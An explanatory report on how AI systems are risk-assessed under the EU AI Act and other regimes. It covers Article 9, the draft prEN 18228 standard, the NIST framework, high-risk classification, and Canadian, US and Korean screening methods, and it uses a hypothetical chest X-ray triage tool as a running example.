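# Risk Assessment of AI Systems Across Areas of Application

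## What an AI risk assessment is and where the requirement comes from

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of the harm an AI system could do in the setting where people will use it. The system's developers list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and judge whether the system can go into use as it stands. Manufacturers of lifts, pacemakers and power tools have worked this way for decades. The practice is newer for AI, and in the European Union the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is turning it from a voluntary exercise into a legal duty. The Act uses the broader term "risk management", which covers the assessment, the measures that reduce the risks, and the developer's monitoring of the system once it is in use.

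### From a model error to an injured person

A hypothetical hospital tool checks each new chest X-ray for signs of a collapsed lung, which occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can quickly become life-threatening. When the tool finds signs of one, it moves the scan to the front of the radiologists' reading queue. It makes no diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The tool handles 50,000 scans a year, of which 500 show the condition. The AI Act calls the company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name the *provider*, and the hospital the *deployer*. The tool's *intended purpose* is the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies for it.

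Suppose the tool fails to recognise a collapsed lung. A model that misses the disease is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. The same error on an archive image in a laboratory would injure nobody. A *hazardous situation*, meaning circumstances that expose people to the hazard, arises when a real patient's scan stays in the ordinary queue and the staff assume that anything urgent has already moved up. A nurse may still notice that the patient is short of breath and ask for an immediate reading. If nobody does, the patient may suffer *harm*, in this case lasting injury or death.

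*Severity* is how bad the harm is. *Probability* is how often the whole chain of events ends in harm, which is less often than the model errs. Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines *risk* as the combination of the two. A developer who reports only an error rate has therefore not yet estimated a risk. A *risk control* is a measure that removes or reduces a risk, such as an alarm for any scan that has waited too long. Whatever risk remains after the provider adds a control is the *residual risk*.

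The Act defines risk but not harm or hazard. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of slides for a public webinar, takes those definitions from older product law, where harm means injury or damage and a hazard is its potential source. The damage need not be physical, because the Act protects people's rights as well as their bodies. A tool that missed collapsed lungs more often in women than in men would raise a question of discrimination as well as a medical one. False alarms can also lead to harm, because each one among the 49,500 scans without a collapsed lung pushes someone else's scan further back in the queue.

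### From ethical principle to legal duty

The duty began as advice. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recounts. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019. To count as trustworthy under the guidelines, a system has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and the group turned that ideal into seven requirements, which Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, describe roughly as follows:

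- human agency and oversight: people can supervise the system and overrule it;
- technical robustness and safety: it is accurate and secure, and there is a plan for when it fails;
- privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data are of good quality;
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI and can trace how it reached a result;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it does not put particular groups at a disadvantage;
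- societal and environmental well-being: its developers consider effects on society, nature and later generations;
- accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, and people whom the system has wronged can obtain redress.

The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI cover risk assessment mainly under accountability, not under a heading of its own. Accountability includes auditability and the minimising and reporting of negative impact, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted in *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The blog also found no clear support in the guidelines for new legislation on AI.

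The guidelines included a trial checklist. After organisations had tested it, the group published the final version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It breaks the seven requirements down into questions that a team answers about its own system. The list is useful for getting engineers, lawyers and managers to discuss the same problems, but it is a weak safeguard because the team assesses itself, no outsider has to see the answers, and a bad answer does not prevent the system's release.

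The guidelines fed into the Commission's White Paper on AI and, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, into discussion of the legislative proposal that the Commission launched on 21 April 2021. The resulting AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Recital 27*, in the Act's preamble, still describes the guidelines' seven principles as non-binding, but several of them became binding requirements for *high-risk AI systems*, the classes of system that carry the most extensive duties under the Act. These requirements include oversight, transparency, data governance and robustness. Societal and environmental well-being does not appear in Irigoyen and colleagues' list of them.

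The Act requires risk management, and its other requirements depend on it. The Act calls for "effective" human oversight and "appropriate" data but doesn't specify how much is enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, explains that each provider uses the risk management system to determine this for its own product. For the X-ray tool, the number of children's scans needed in the training data depends on what happens to children if the tool fails on their scans.

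### What Article 9 demands

The requirement to assess risk comes from Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as it appears in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. It applies only to high-risk AI systems and takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

Paragraph 1 obliges the provider to set up a risk management system, document it and keep it running. Paragraph 2 makes this a continuous process over the AI system's whole life, with four steps. The provider must:

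- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and also under *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems;
- (c) evaluate further risks that come to light in data from the system's use after release;
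- (d) adopt measures against the risks from step (a).

An emergency doctor who assumes an X-ray is normal because the tool did not flag it would be misusing the tool in a foreseeable way. Of the four steps, only (b) mentions such misuse. Read literally, they would require the provider to evaluate this risk but not to identify it or adopt measures against it. *Recital 65* closes most of this gap by stating that the provider should also identify and mitigate risks in light of foreseeable misuse. It adds that the provider should explain its choice of measures and, when relevant, involve outside experts and stakeholders.

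Paragraph 3 narrows the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider cannot hire more radiologists for a hospital that has too few at night, but it can warn in the instructions that reordering the queue does not help when nobody is reading it. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. A more sensitive X-ray tool would catch more collapsed lungs but also move more false alarms to the front of the queue. Radiologists who see many false alarms may stop taking the flag seriously, which weakens human oversight.

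The central decision, under paragraph 5, is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must be able to judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. It can use three kinds of measures to reduce risk to that level: design that eliminates or reduces a risk as far as is technically feasible, protective measures against risks it cannot eliminate, and information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. It must also take into account the knowledge and experience it can expect deployers to have.

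Readers of Article 9 disagree on whether those three kinds of measure form a ranking. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers, finds no order of priority in the article. The European Commission's slides call the three safety by design, protective measures and information for safety, the names safety engineers use for a ranked list. Article 9's wording seems to favour a ranking, because a provider can only know which risks it cannot eliminate after trying to eliminate them.

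Under paragraphs 6 to 8, the provider tests the system to find out which measures it needs and to show that it performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider does this at suitable points during development and always before release, and may include trials in real-world conditions. It must set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For example, the provider of the X-ray tool would write down what share of collapsed lungs the tool must catch before testing it.

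Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets a provider that already has to manage risks under other Union law, such as a maker of medical devices, include all these steps in its existing procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, did not change the ten paragraphs. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on such combined procedures by 1 August 2027, and it creates a way to limit the Article 9 duties for certain products whose own safety law protects people at least as well.

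### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

A provider looking for practical help with Article 9 will soon find standards that use "risk" in a different sense. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. That effect can be positive, so a product selling far better than planned counts as a risk. ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document from 2023, applies this approach to AI. In product safety, by contrast, risk always concerns harm to someone who uses the product or comes into contact with it.

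The two meanings can differ widely. For the company behind the X-ray tool, the risk of a missed collapsed lung is a lawsuit and perhaps a lost contract. Buying insurance reduces the company's risk without changing the patient's. If the tool delays treatment and nobody traces the injuries back to it, the company faces almost no risk, though the risk to patients may be large. The interests of the company and its patients often align, and the company may well find ISO/IEC 23894 useful for assigning roles and budgets, but following it does not establish that the tool is safe enough for patients.

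The European Commission's analysts reached a similar view when they compared ISO/IEC 23894 and the related management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act. They found that the standards define risk differently from the Act, focus on the organisation with little attention to the product, contain much guidance but few requirements, and have gaps in technical coverage. An auditor can check a product against requirements much more easily than against guidance.

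The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have therefore drafted their own text, prEN 18228. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), builds on established product-safety principles and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It takes its definitions of risk management and of the *risk management file*, the records and documents that risk management produces, from medical-device publications. It includes an annex on ISO 31000 for information only. The exclusion of organisational risk may have taken some time to settle, since a trade-union bulletin from February, ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), still described the draft as covering risks with potential impacts on organisations as well as on individuals.

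Product safety is an imperfect fit too. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act, unlike other product-safety rules, also guards against adverse effects on fundamental rights. Device makers have long graded burns and fractures but have much less experience grading discrimination or a loss of privacy. VDE notes that providers will now need criteria for when risks to fundamental rights are acceptable.

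### The process in the draft European standard

prEN 18228 is not yet a finished standard; the German standards body was taking comments until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Its chapters nonetheless give the clearest available picture of the work that Article 9 calls for. The right-hand column applies each stage to the X-ray tool.

| Stage | What the provider does | The X-ray tool |
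|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes a policy and a plan, assigns competent staff, and fixes *risk acceptability criteria*, the rules for deciding whether a risk may remain | Decides in advance how much risk from delayed readings it would accept |
| Risk analysis | Describes intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, finds hazards and hazardous situations, estimates each risk | Follows misses and false alarms through to their effects on patients |
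| Risk evaluation | Compares each estimate with the criteria | Concludes that the risk from misses is too high to leave alone |
| Testing | Plans, runs and reports tests | Runs the tool on scans with known diagnoses |
| Risk control | Works down from design to protective measures to information, verifies each measure, evaluates what remains | Retrains the model, adds the waiting-time alarm, warns staff that "unflagged" does not mean "healthy" |
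| Overall residual risk | Judges all the remaining risks together | Considers the remaining misses and false alarms as a whole |
| Review | Checks the risk management work before release and at intervals afterwards | Confirms that the file is complete, or sends the work back |
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews information, and acts on it | Looks for missed cases in hospitals and reopens the analysis if they rise |

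The criteria come before the analysis because a provider that chose them after seeing its estimates could set them to accept whatever its system happened to achieve. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria but specifies no acceptable level of risk. The choice of criteria matters because, as VDE explains, a provider may not market a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable.

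The work is also less linear than the table makes it look, because a risk control can create a new hazard. If the waiting-time alarm goes off all day, for example, staff will learn to ignore it, and the provider has to add that hazard to its list and return to the analysis.

### The NIST framework

The best-known American counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued it in 2023 for organisations in any sector. Irigoyen and colleagues outline its four functions. Under *Govern*, an organisation sets up oversight and accountability for AI risk. Under *Map*, it establishes the context of use and who has a stake in it. *Measure* covers the likelihood and impact of each risk, expressed in numbers where possible and otherwise in words. *Manage* covers the response, including controls and continued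 monitoring.

Much of this matches the European draft. Govern corresponds roughly to preparation, Map to the opening part of risk analysis, Measure to estimation and testing, and Manage to risk control and monitoring. Unlike the draft, the NIST framework places harm to people, to organisations and to wider systems such as the environment side by side. The two also differ in legal force, because a company that ignores NIST's advice to halt a system with unacceptable risks does not break the law merely by doing so. A provider that has worked through the four functions will have done a fair part of what Article 9 requires. It would still have to separate the risks to patients from the risks to itself, and judge the residual risk from every hazard against criteria fixed in advance.

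## Describing the system and deciding how much assessment it needs

A risk assessment starts with a written description of the system. The team needs to agree which patients, machines and staff the system will involve before it can tell which of the system's errors are hazards. Otherwise, its members may be assessing different products without noticing. The description also determines much of the system's legal position, because the AI Act classifies systems mainly by the use their providers intend.

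### What goes into the description

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes what the provider says in sales materials, as well as in the instructions for use and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider should describe each context in which it expects customers to use the system, and state any limits the same way in every document. If a brochure for the X-ray tool promises emergency doctors an answer within seconds, the provider will struggle to argue later that they misused the tool by relying on its flag.

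Narrowing the intended purpose does little to shorten the assessment, because it mostly turns intended uses into foreseeable misuse. A provider that excludes infants from the X-ray tool no longer has to show that the tool works on them, but somebody will eventually run an infant's scan through it, and Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate what happens then. Some misuse comes from managers rather than the people who operate the tool. Hospital managers who hear that the tool puts urgent scans first may decide that they need fewer radiologists at night.

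Developers in many fields describe operating conditions using a term from automated driving, the *operational design domain*. SAE International, the engineering body that standardises the vocabulary of automated driving, uses it for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. A motorway driving system might have a domain of divided roads with visible lane markings, in daylight, below a set speed. The idea is useful because it prompts developers to ask how the system will detect that it has left the domain and what it will do next. A car can hand control back to the driver or stop. The X-ray tool can leave a scan where it was in the queue and show on the screen that it did not check it. Leaving the domain is harder to detect in medicine than in driving, because a slow change in a hospital's mix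 of patients is less obvious than rain on a windscreen.

The description should also name the users and, separately, the people the system affects. Radiologists use the X-ray tool, but it affects all patients, including those whose scans it does not flag. The provider also lists the parts it bought from others. It may have licensed the image-recognition model from one company, while the hospital's queue software comes from another. An update to either can change what happens to a patient even if the provider's own code stays the same.

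### Two descriptions of the X-ray tool

Here is a description that could come from a real brochure:

> An AI solution that supports radiology departments by prioritising urgent chest X-rays.

Nothing in it is false, but a team could not assess the tool from it. A usable version is longer and duller:

> The tool analyses frontal chest X-rays of patients aged one year and over for signs of a collapsed lung. When it finds them, it moves the scan to the front of the radiologists' reading queue. It does not diagnose a collapsed lung or rule one out, and a radiologist reads every scan. It accepts digital images from the fixed and mobile machines listed in the manual, with the patient standing, sitting or lying down. If it cannot process an image, the scan keeps its place and the screen shows "not checked". The tool brings no benefit when nobody is reading the queue. Its users are radiologists and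 the radiographers who take the images. Emergency doctors and nurses can see the flag, but must not treat its absence as a normal result. The image-recognition model comes from an outside supplier, and the tool's provider retests the tool before installing any new version.

Each detail in the longer version answers a question that the short one leaves open, and behind each question there is a hazard.

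| Left open by the short description | Hazard that stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Which patients? | The model misreads infants, whose chests look different on an X-ray |
| Which images? | When a patient lies flat, escaped air often gathers at the front of the chest, where a frontal image shows it poorly, and the tool misses it |
| What happens to a scan that the tool cannot process? | The scan waits in the ordinary queue while staff believe that the tool has checked it |
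| Does the absence of a flag mean anything? | An emergency doctor takes an unflagged scan to be normal |
| Is anyone reading? | At night the tool reorders scans that nobody will open until morning |
| Whose software is inside? | A supplier's update changes which scans the tool flags, and nobody retests it |

The longer description forces the provider to make decisions, though it removes none of these hazards. Once the provider has written "lying down", it must either test the tool on such images or delete the words and work out what happens when a radiographer sends one anyway.

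### Where screening starts in the AI Act

Full risk management takes months of work, which would be wasted on a simple system such as a spam filter. Lawmakers therefore add a screening step that quickly sorts systems by how much assessment they need. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, divides AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans nine practices regardless of any assessment, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that produce fake nude images of real people.

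A provider must also check whether its system counts as an AI system under the Act. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot that interprets a library visitor's question does this, but a web page that looks up the library's opening hours in a table does not.

Most of the difficulty lies in the high-risk class. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk either through existing product law or because its use is listed in Annex III. The Commission published draft guidelines on both routes on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July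 and promised a final version by the end of 2026, but had not released one by early December. The vendor advises providers who classify a system differently from the draft to document their reasons, since market surveillance authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation.

### The route through product law

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on the safety of particular products, including lifts, toys, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is either such a product or a *safety component* of one, and the product requires a *third-party conformity assessment*, a check by an independent body before sale.

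A product stays in the class even if its manufacturer can choose to avoid that independent check. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, the European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance. The European Commission reads this as a choice of procedure that does not affect classification. In recital 20 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council also confirm that high-risk AI inside a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor where product law allows self-assessment.

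The meaning of "safety component" has caused more trouble. Under the Commission's draft, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, as with a camera system that stops a factory robot when someone steps into its cell. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. Software that tunes a household gas boiler for efficiency would qualify if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits would not, because a fault would lead to a cold room or a higher bill.

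That draft predates the amendment and uses the Act's original definition. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced that definition because they judged it unclear and likely to cover too many systems. Under recital 7 of the amendment, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose set by the provider, and systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance are excluded. The draft guidelines classify a car's lane-assistance system, sold to improve the driver's experience, as a safety component because it could steer the car into a collision. The Commission will have to check such examples against the new wording before it finishes the guidelines.

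Article 9 may not apply directly even to a system that is high-risk by this route. For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply in full. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and lawmakers are to write matching requirements into the sector's own rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Parliament had wanted to move every product law in Section A, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, but the final text moved only this one. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, as a result, a manufacturer will in principle no longer need separate assessments of its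 safety component under the AI Act and of the whole machine under machinery law.

### The route through Annex III

Annex III covers systems that need not be part of any regulated product. It lists specific uses within eight areas. Only these uses count, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in a listed area. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft.

- Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, for instance by matching camera footage against a database of faces.
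- Critical infrastructure: safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure.
- Education and vocational training: deciding on admissions, marking work or watching for cheating in exams.
- Employment: recruiting and selecting people, and managing them at work.
- Essential private and public services: judging eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, or sorting emergency calls.
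- Law enforcement: assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will reoffend.
- Migration, asylum and border control: helping officials to examine visa and asylum applications.
- Justice and democratic processes: assisting judges, or influencing how people vote.

The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can extend it. Small differences in purpose can determine whether a system is high-risk. For example, the list includes systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that score only companies. It also includes software that sorts emergency calls by urgency, but not software that only transcribes them, even though a transcription error could also send an ambulance to the wrong street.

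Keeping a person in charge does not take a system out of the high-risk class. This will surprise many providers, who usually defend such products by saying that a human makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it is not grounds for leaving the class.

A provider also cannot easily avoid high-risk classification with a disclaimer. If its materials present a system as suitable for almost anything, the draft treats the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the sales examples promote them. This affects products built on general-purpose models most, since these models have no fixed purpose.

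### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class if its task is minor enough. Article 6(3) gives four conditions, and one is sufficient:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a text that someone has written;
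- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing files.

Under the European Commission's draft, the exception depends on whether a system influences the decision. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can use the exception, but loses it if it starts to label documents "useful" or "less useful", because such labels influence the official's judgement. Similarly, a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant law is preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in the case is not. The draft assesses modules together when they jointly influence a decision, so providers cannot avoid the rule by splitting a product into small modules that are each harmless alone. The same applies to AI agents that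 act in a linked chain.

A listed system that *profiles* people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health or reliability. The people profiled need not be those the decision concerns. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for odd patterns in a company's past hiring decisions, which would normally meet the third condition. If the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them, and the exception no longer applies.

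Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Before release, they must write down the system's intended purpose, why it falls within Annex III, which condition they rely on and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. They must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept both duties but shortened the registration form. An authority can ask for the record at any time and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

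None of these steps measures how much harm the system is likely to cause. The draft states explicitly that risk is not assessed separately beyond the four conditions. A CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk even if it has an excellent record. Hospital software that estimates healing times to plan beds is not high-risk, though a bad estimate could conceivably lead to a patient being discharged too soon. Classifying systems by purpose is quicker and makes the result easier to predict. However, a provider whose system falls outside the high-risk class learns only that the law does not require the full procedure, not that the system is safe.

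### The dates now in force

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had proposed a date that depended on when standards were ready, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. Delayed standards were one reason for the postponement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, counts one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

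A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Under the Commission's draft, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This gives providers a reason not to redesign their systems. The provider of the X-ray tool could sell it to one hospital in July 2028 and then avoid the AI Act's requirements by leaving the design unchanged, even if a redesigned version would miss fewer collapsed lungs. Medical-device law would still apply to the tool, which limits the harm, but no comparable safety law covers a recruitment tool.

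### Three systems classified

**The X-ray tool** is high-risk through product law. It examines medical images for signs of disease, which makes it a medical device, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires an independent check of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The argument over safety components does not apply because the tool is itself the product. The Article 6(3) exception does not apply either, because it covers only systems that are high-risk through Annex III. The duties begin on 2 August 2028.

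The provider might try to avoid all this by describing the tool as queue-management software that performs no clinical assessment, but that would be hard to reconcile with what the model does. Even if an authority accepted the description, the tool would probably fall under Annex III, which lists triage systems for emergency patients. The European Commission gives the example of software that prioritises patients in emergency departments without any clinical assessment. The provider would then have to follow a different route, with a deadline eight months earlier.

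**The CV-ranking tool** compares applicants' CVs with a job description and gives the recruiter a list of the best five. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the Commission's draft describes almost exactly this product. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but it is still a main input to their decision, and it could place women or people with disabilities lower. Because the tool evaluates people from their personal data, the bar on profiling would rule out the exception even if one of the four conditions seemed to fit. The duties that apply to it begin on 2 December 2027. A version that only converted CVs into a common format would count as preparatory and could use the exception, but adding a "suitability" score would make it high-risk again.

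**The library's chatbot** tells visitors when the building is open. Annex III does not list this use, and the chatbot is not a regulated product, so it is not high-risk. The provider must still make sure that visitors know they are talking to a machine. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Act's transparency duties start on 2 August 2026, so the chatbot is subject to legal duties well before the other two systems are.

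An hour-long assessment would still be sensible for the library. Someone may travel across town because of a wrong answer, and a person in distress will eventually write to the chatbot at night. A link to the official timetable and a crisis line number would address most of these risks. The classification also applies only to the current use. If the library's personnel office began using the chatbot to score job applicants, that would change the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and the library would take on the duties of a provider under Article 25.

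### How often the answer is unclear

Those cases were chosen to be fairly easy. The best-known attempt to classify a larger set of real systems is the *Risk Classification Study*, published in 2023 by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. Its team applied the rules of the proposed Act to 106 AI systems used in company functions such as marketing, production and human resources. The team classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere between 18 and 58 per cent, compared with the 5 to 15 per cent that the Commission had assumed when it proposed the law.

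The percentages do not describe the whole market, because the team chose which systems to include, and they are based on a draft of the Act. Legislators have since settled the wording of the Article 6(3) exception, and the Commission has provided well over a hundred pages of examples. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure and product safety, which the guidelines now cover at length. The share of unclear cases is therefore probably lower today, though no one appears to have repeated the classification. People interviewed about the Act have put the same system into different classes, so some disagreement will remain whatever the guidance. A provider in doubt risks less by treating a system as high-risk. Doing so without need wastes money, but failing to do so when the system is high-risk can mean a fine and a hurried assessment of a product that people are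 already using.

### Scoring the system instead

Canada's federal government screens systems with a points-based online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for how departments operate, requires any department that automates administrative decisions, in whole or in part, to complete it before the system goes live. The version in use in 2025 had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps the department has taken to reduce the risk. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the data, the type of decision and its impact on people. The mitigation questions cover, among other things, whom the department consulted and how it checks the quality of its data.

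Each answer earns points. The raw score is the sum of the risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department has at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15 per cent off the raw score. Otherwise, the score stays the same. The final percentage places the system in one of four levels, and the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets duties for each level.

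| Level | Score | Expected impact | Outside expert review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversed | Not required | May be automated |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one expert or body | May be automated |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert or body | A person decides |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two | A person decides |

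A system with a raw score of 55 per cent is in Level III. If it earns 80 per cent of the mitigation points, its score becomes 55 × 0.85, or about 47 per cent. This moves it to Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to take the final decision. With 79 per cent of the mitigation points, it would stay in Level III. This is a large effect for one or two answers to have, given that the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

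The Canadian method has an advantage over the European list because its duties are graduated. It also covers systems that no legislator thought to name, and departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge them. Its main weakness is that it adds points together, so a system that could do one kind of grave harm may score few points elsewhere and finish with a moderate total. The weights are also based on judgement, even though the percentages look exact, and nobody has shown that a system scoring 60 does more harm than one scoring 40. The score is most useful for prompting questions that a department might otherwise skip.

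### Leaving the judgement to the agency

In the United States, federal agencies decide which of their AI uses need extra care, within limits that the White House sets. The current test is in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. A use of AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including many in medicine, policing and the award of public benefits, but an agency can conclude in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition.

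For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The rules apply only to the government's own use of AI, so they would cover a federal veterans' hospital using the X-ray tool but not a private hospital that bought it.

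The American approach depends mostly on how an agency interprets "principal basis", which makes it very different from the European draft. An agency could argue that the X-ray tool is not a principal basis for anything, because a radiologist reads every scan. It could also conclude that the tool is one, because it determines how long a patient waits, and the wait matters most for a collapsed lung. The Commission's approach rules out the first argument for systems on the Annex III list, but it also catches some systems in which the human check works. An agency knows its own operations better than any legislator, so its judgement could be the most accurate of the three methods, but it also has to do the extra work that follows a "yes" and usually wants to use the system.

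South Korea combines a list of fields with an official ruling on request. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan screening. A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. This option would be available to a company with one of appliedAI's unclear cases. If the system qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan, human supervision, measures to protect users, a way to explain the system's results as far as technically possible, and records of all this. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

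## Finding what could go wrong

The longer description of the X-ray tool revealed six hazards, but only because somebody thought to ask six good questions. A risk assessment needs a more reliable way to find hazards, since nobody can estimate or reduce a risk that hasn't been identified. The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC includes a step between describing the system and searching for hazards, in which the provider identifies the system's characteristics that affect risk.

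Whichever method produced it, each entry on the list should name the hazard, the hazardous situation and the harm. "False negatives" is too vague to work with. A better entry is "The model misses a collapsed lung, the scan waits overnight in the ordinary queue, and the patient gets worse before anybody reads it", because the team can see three places to intervene.

### Checklists and question banks

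The easiest way to start is to answer an existing list of questions. ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list, includes questions on whether users could come to rely too heavily on the system and what the developers have done about it. For the X-ray tool, an honest answer would include the risk that an emergency doctor takes a missing flag for a normal result.

*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) collected 382 questions from five frameworks, including ALTAI and the Canadian questionnaire, and reduced them to 245 in 26 risk categories through merging, trials and revision. The questions have three levels of detail, so executives can stop at the general ones while developers continue to the specific ones. In a trial with eight AI projects, the researchers asked each team three to five questions on each of eight ethical principles in a 90-minute interview,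 which would have been too short to cover all 245.

Most of the questions are yes-or-no, and Lee and colleagues warn that this can encourage box-ticking unless each answer comes with evidence. If the X-ray team has to state how many scans came from each age group, rather than just answer "yes" to a question about testing on all relevant patients, it will notice that it has very few from small children. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, also recommends checklists or questions, but notes that organisations often carry out the assessment only once.

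### Catalogues and past incidents

Catalogues list risks instead of questions. The best known is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, which brings together risks from many earlier classifications. Irigoyen and colleagues explain that it sorts them by cause and by domain. The cause covers who or what brought the risk about, whether it was on purpose, and when. The seven domains are discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, social and environmental harm, and failures of the AI itself.

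The X-ray team can go through the seven domains in an afternoon. It finds little under misinformation but adds an entry under privacy, because the outside supplier may ask for copies of patients' scans to investigate errors. Khlaaf (2023) objects in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that such catalogues do not show how a harm applies to a particular system or how likely it is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the entries also overlap. Twenty lines copied from a catalogue may therefore amount to only a handful of hazards.

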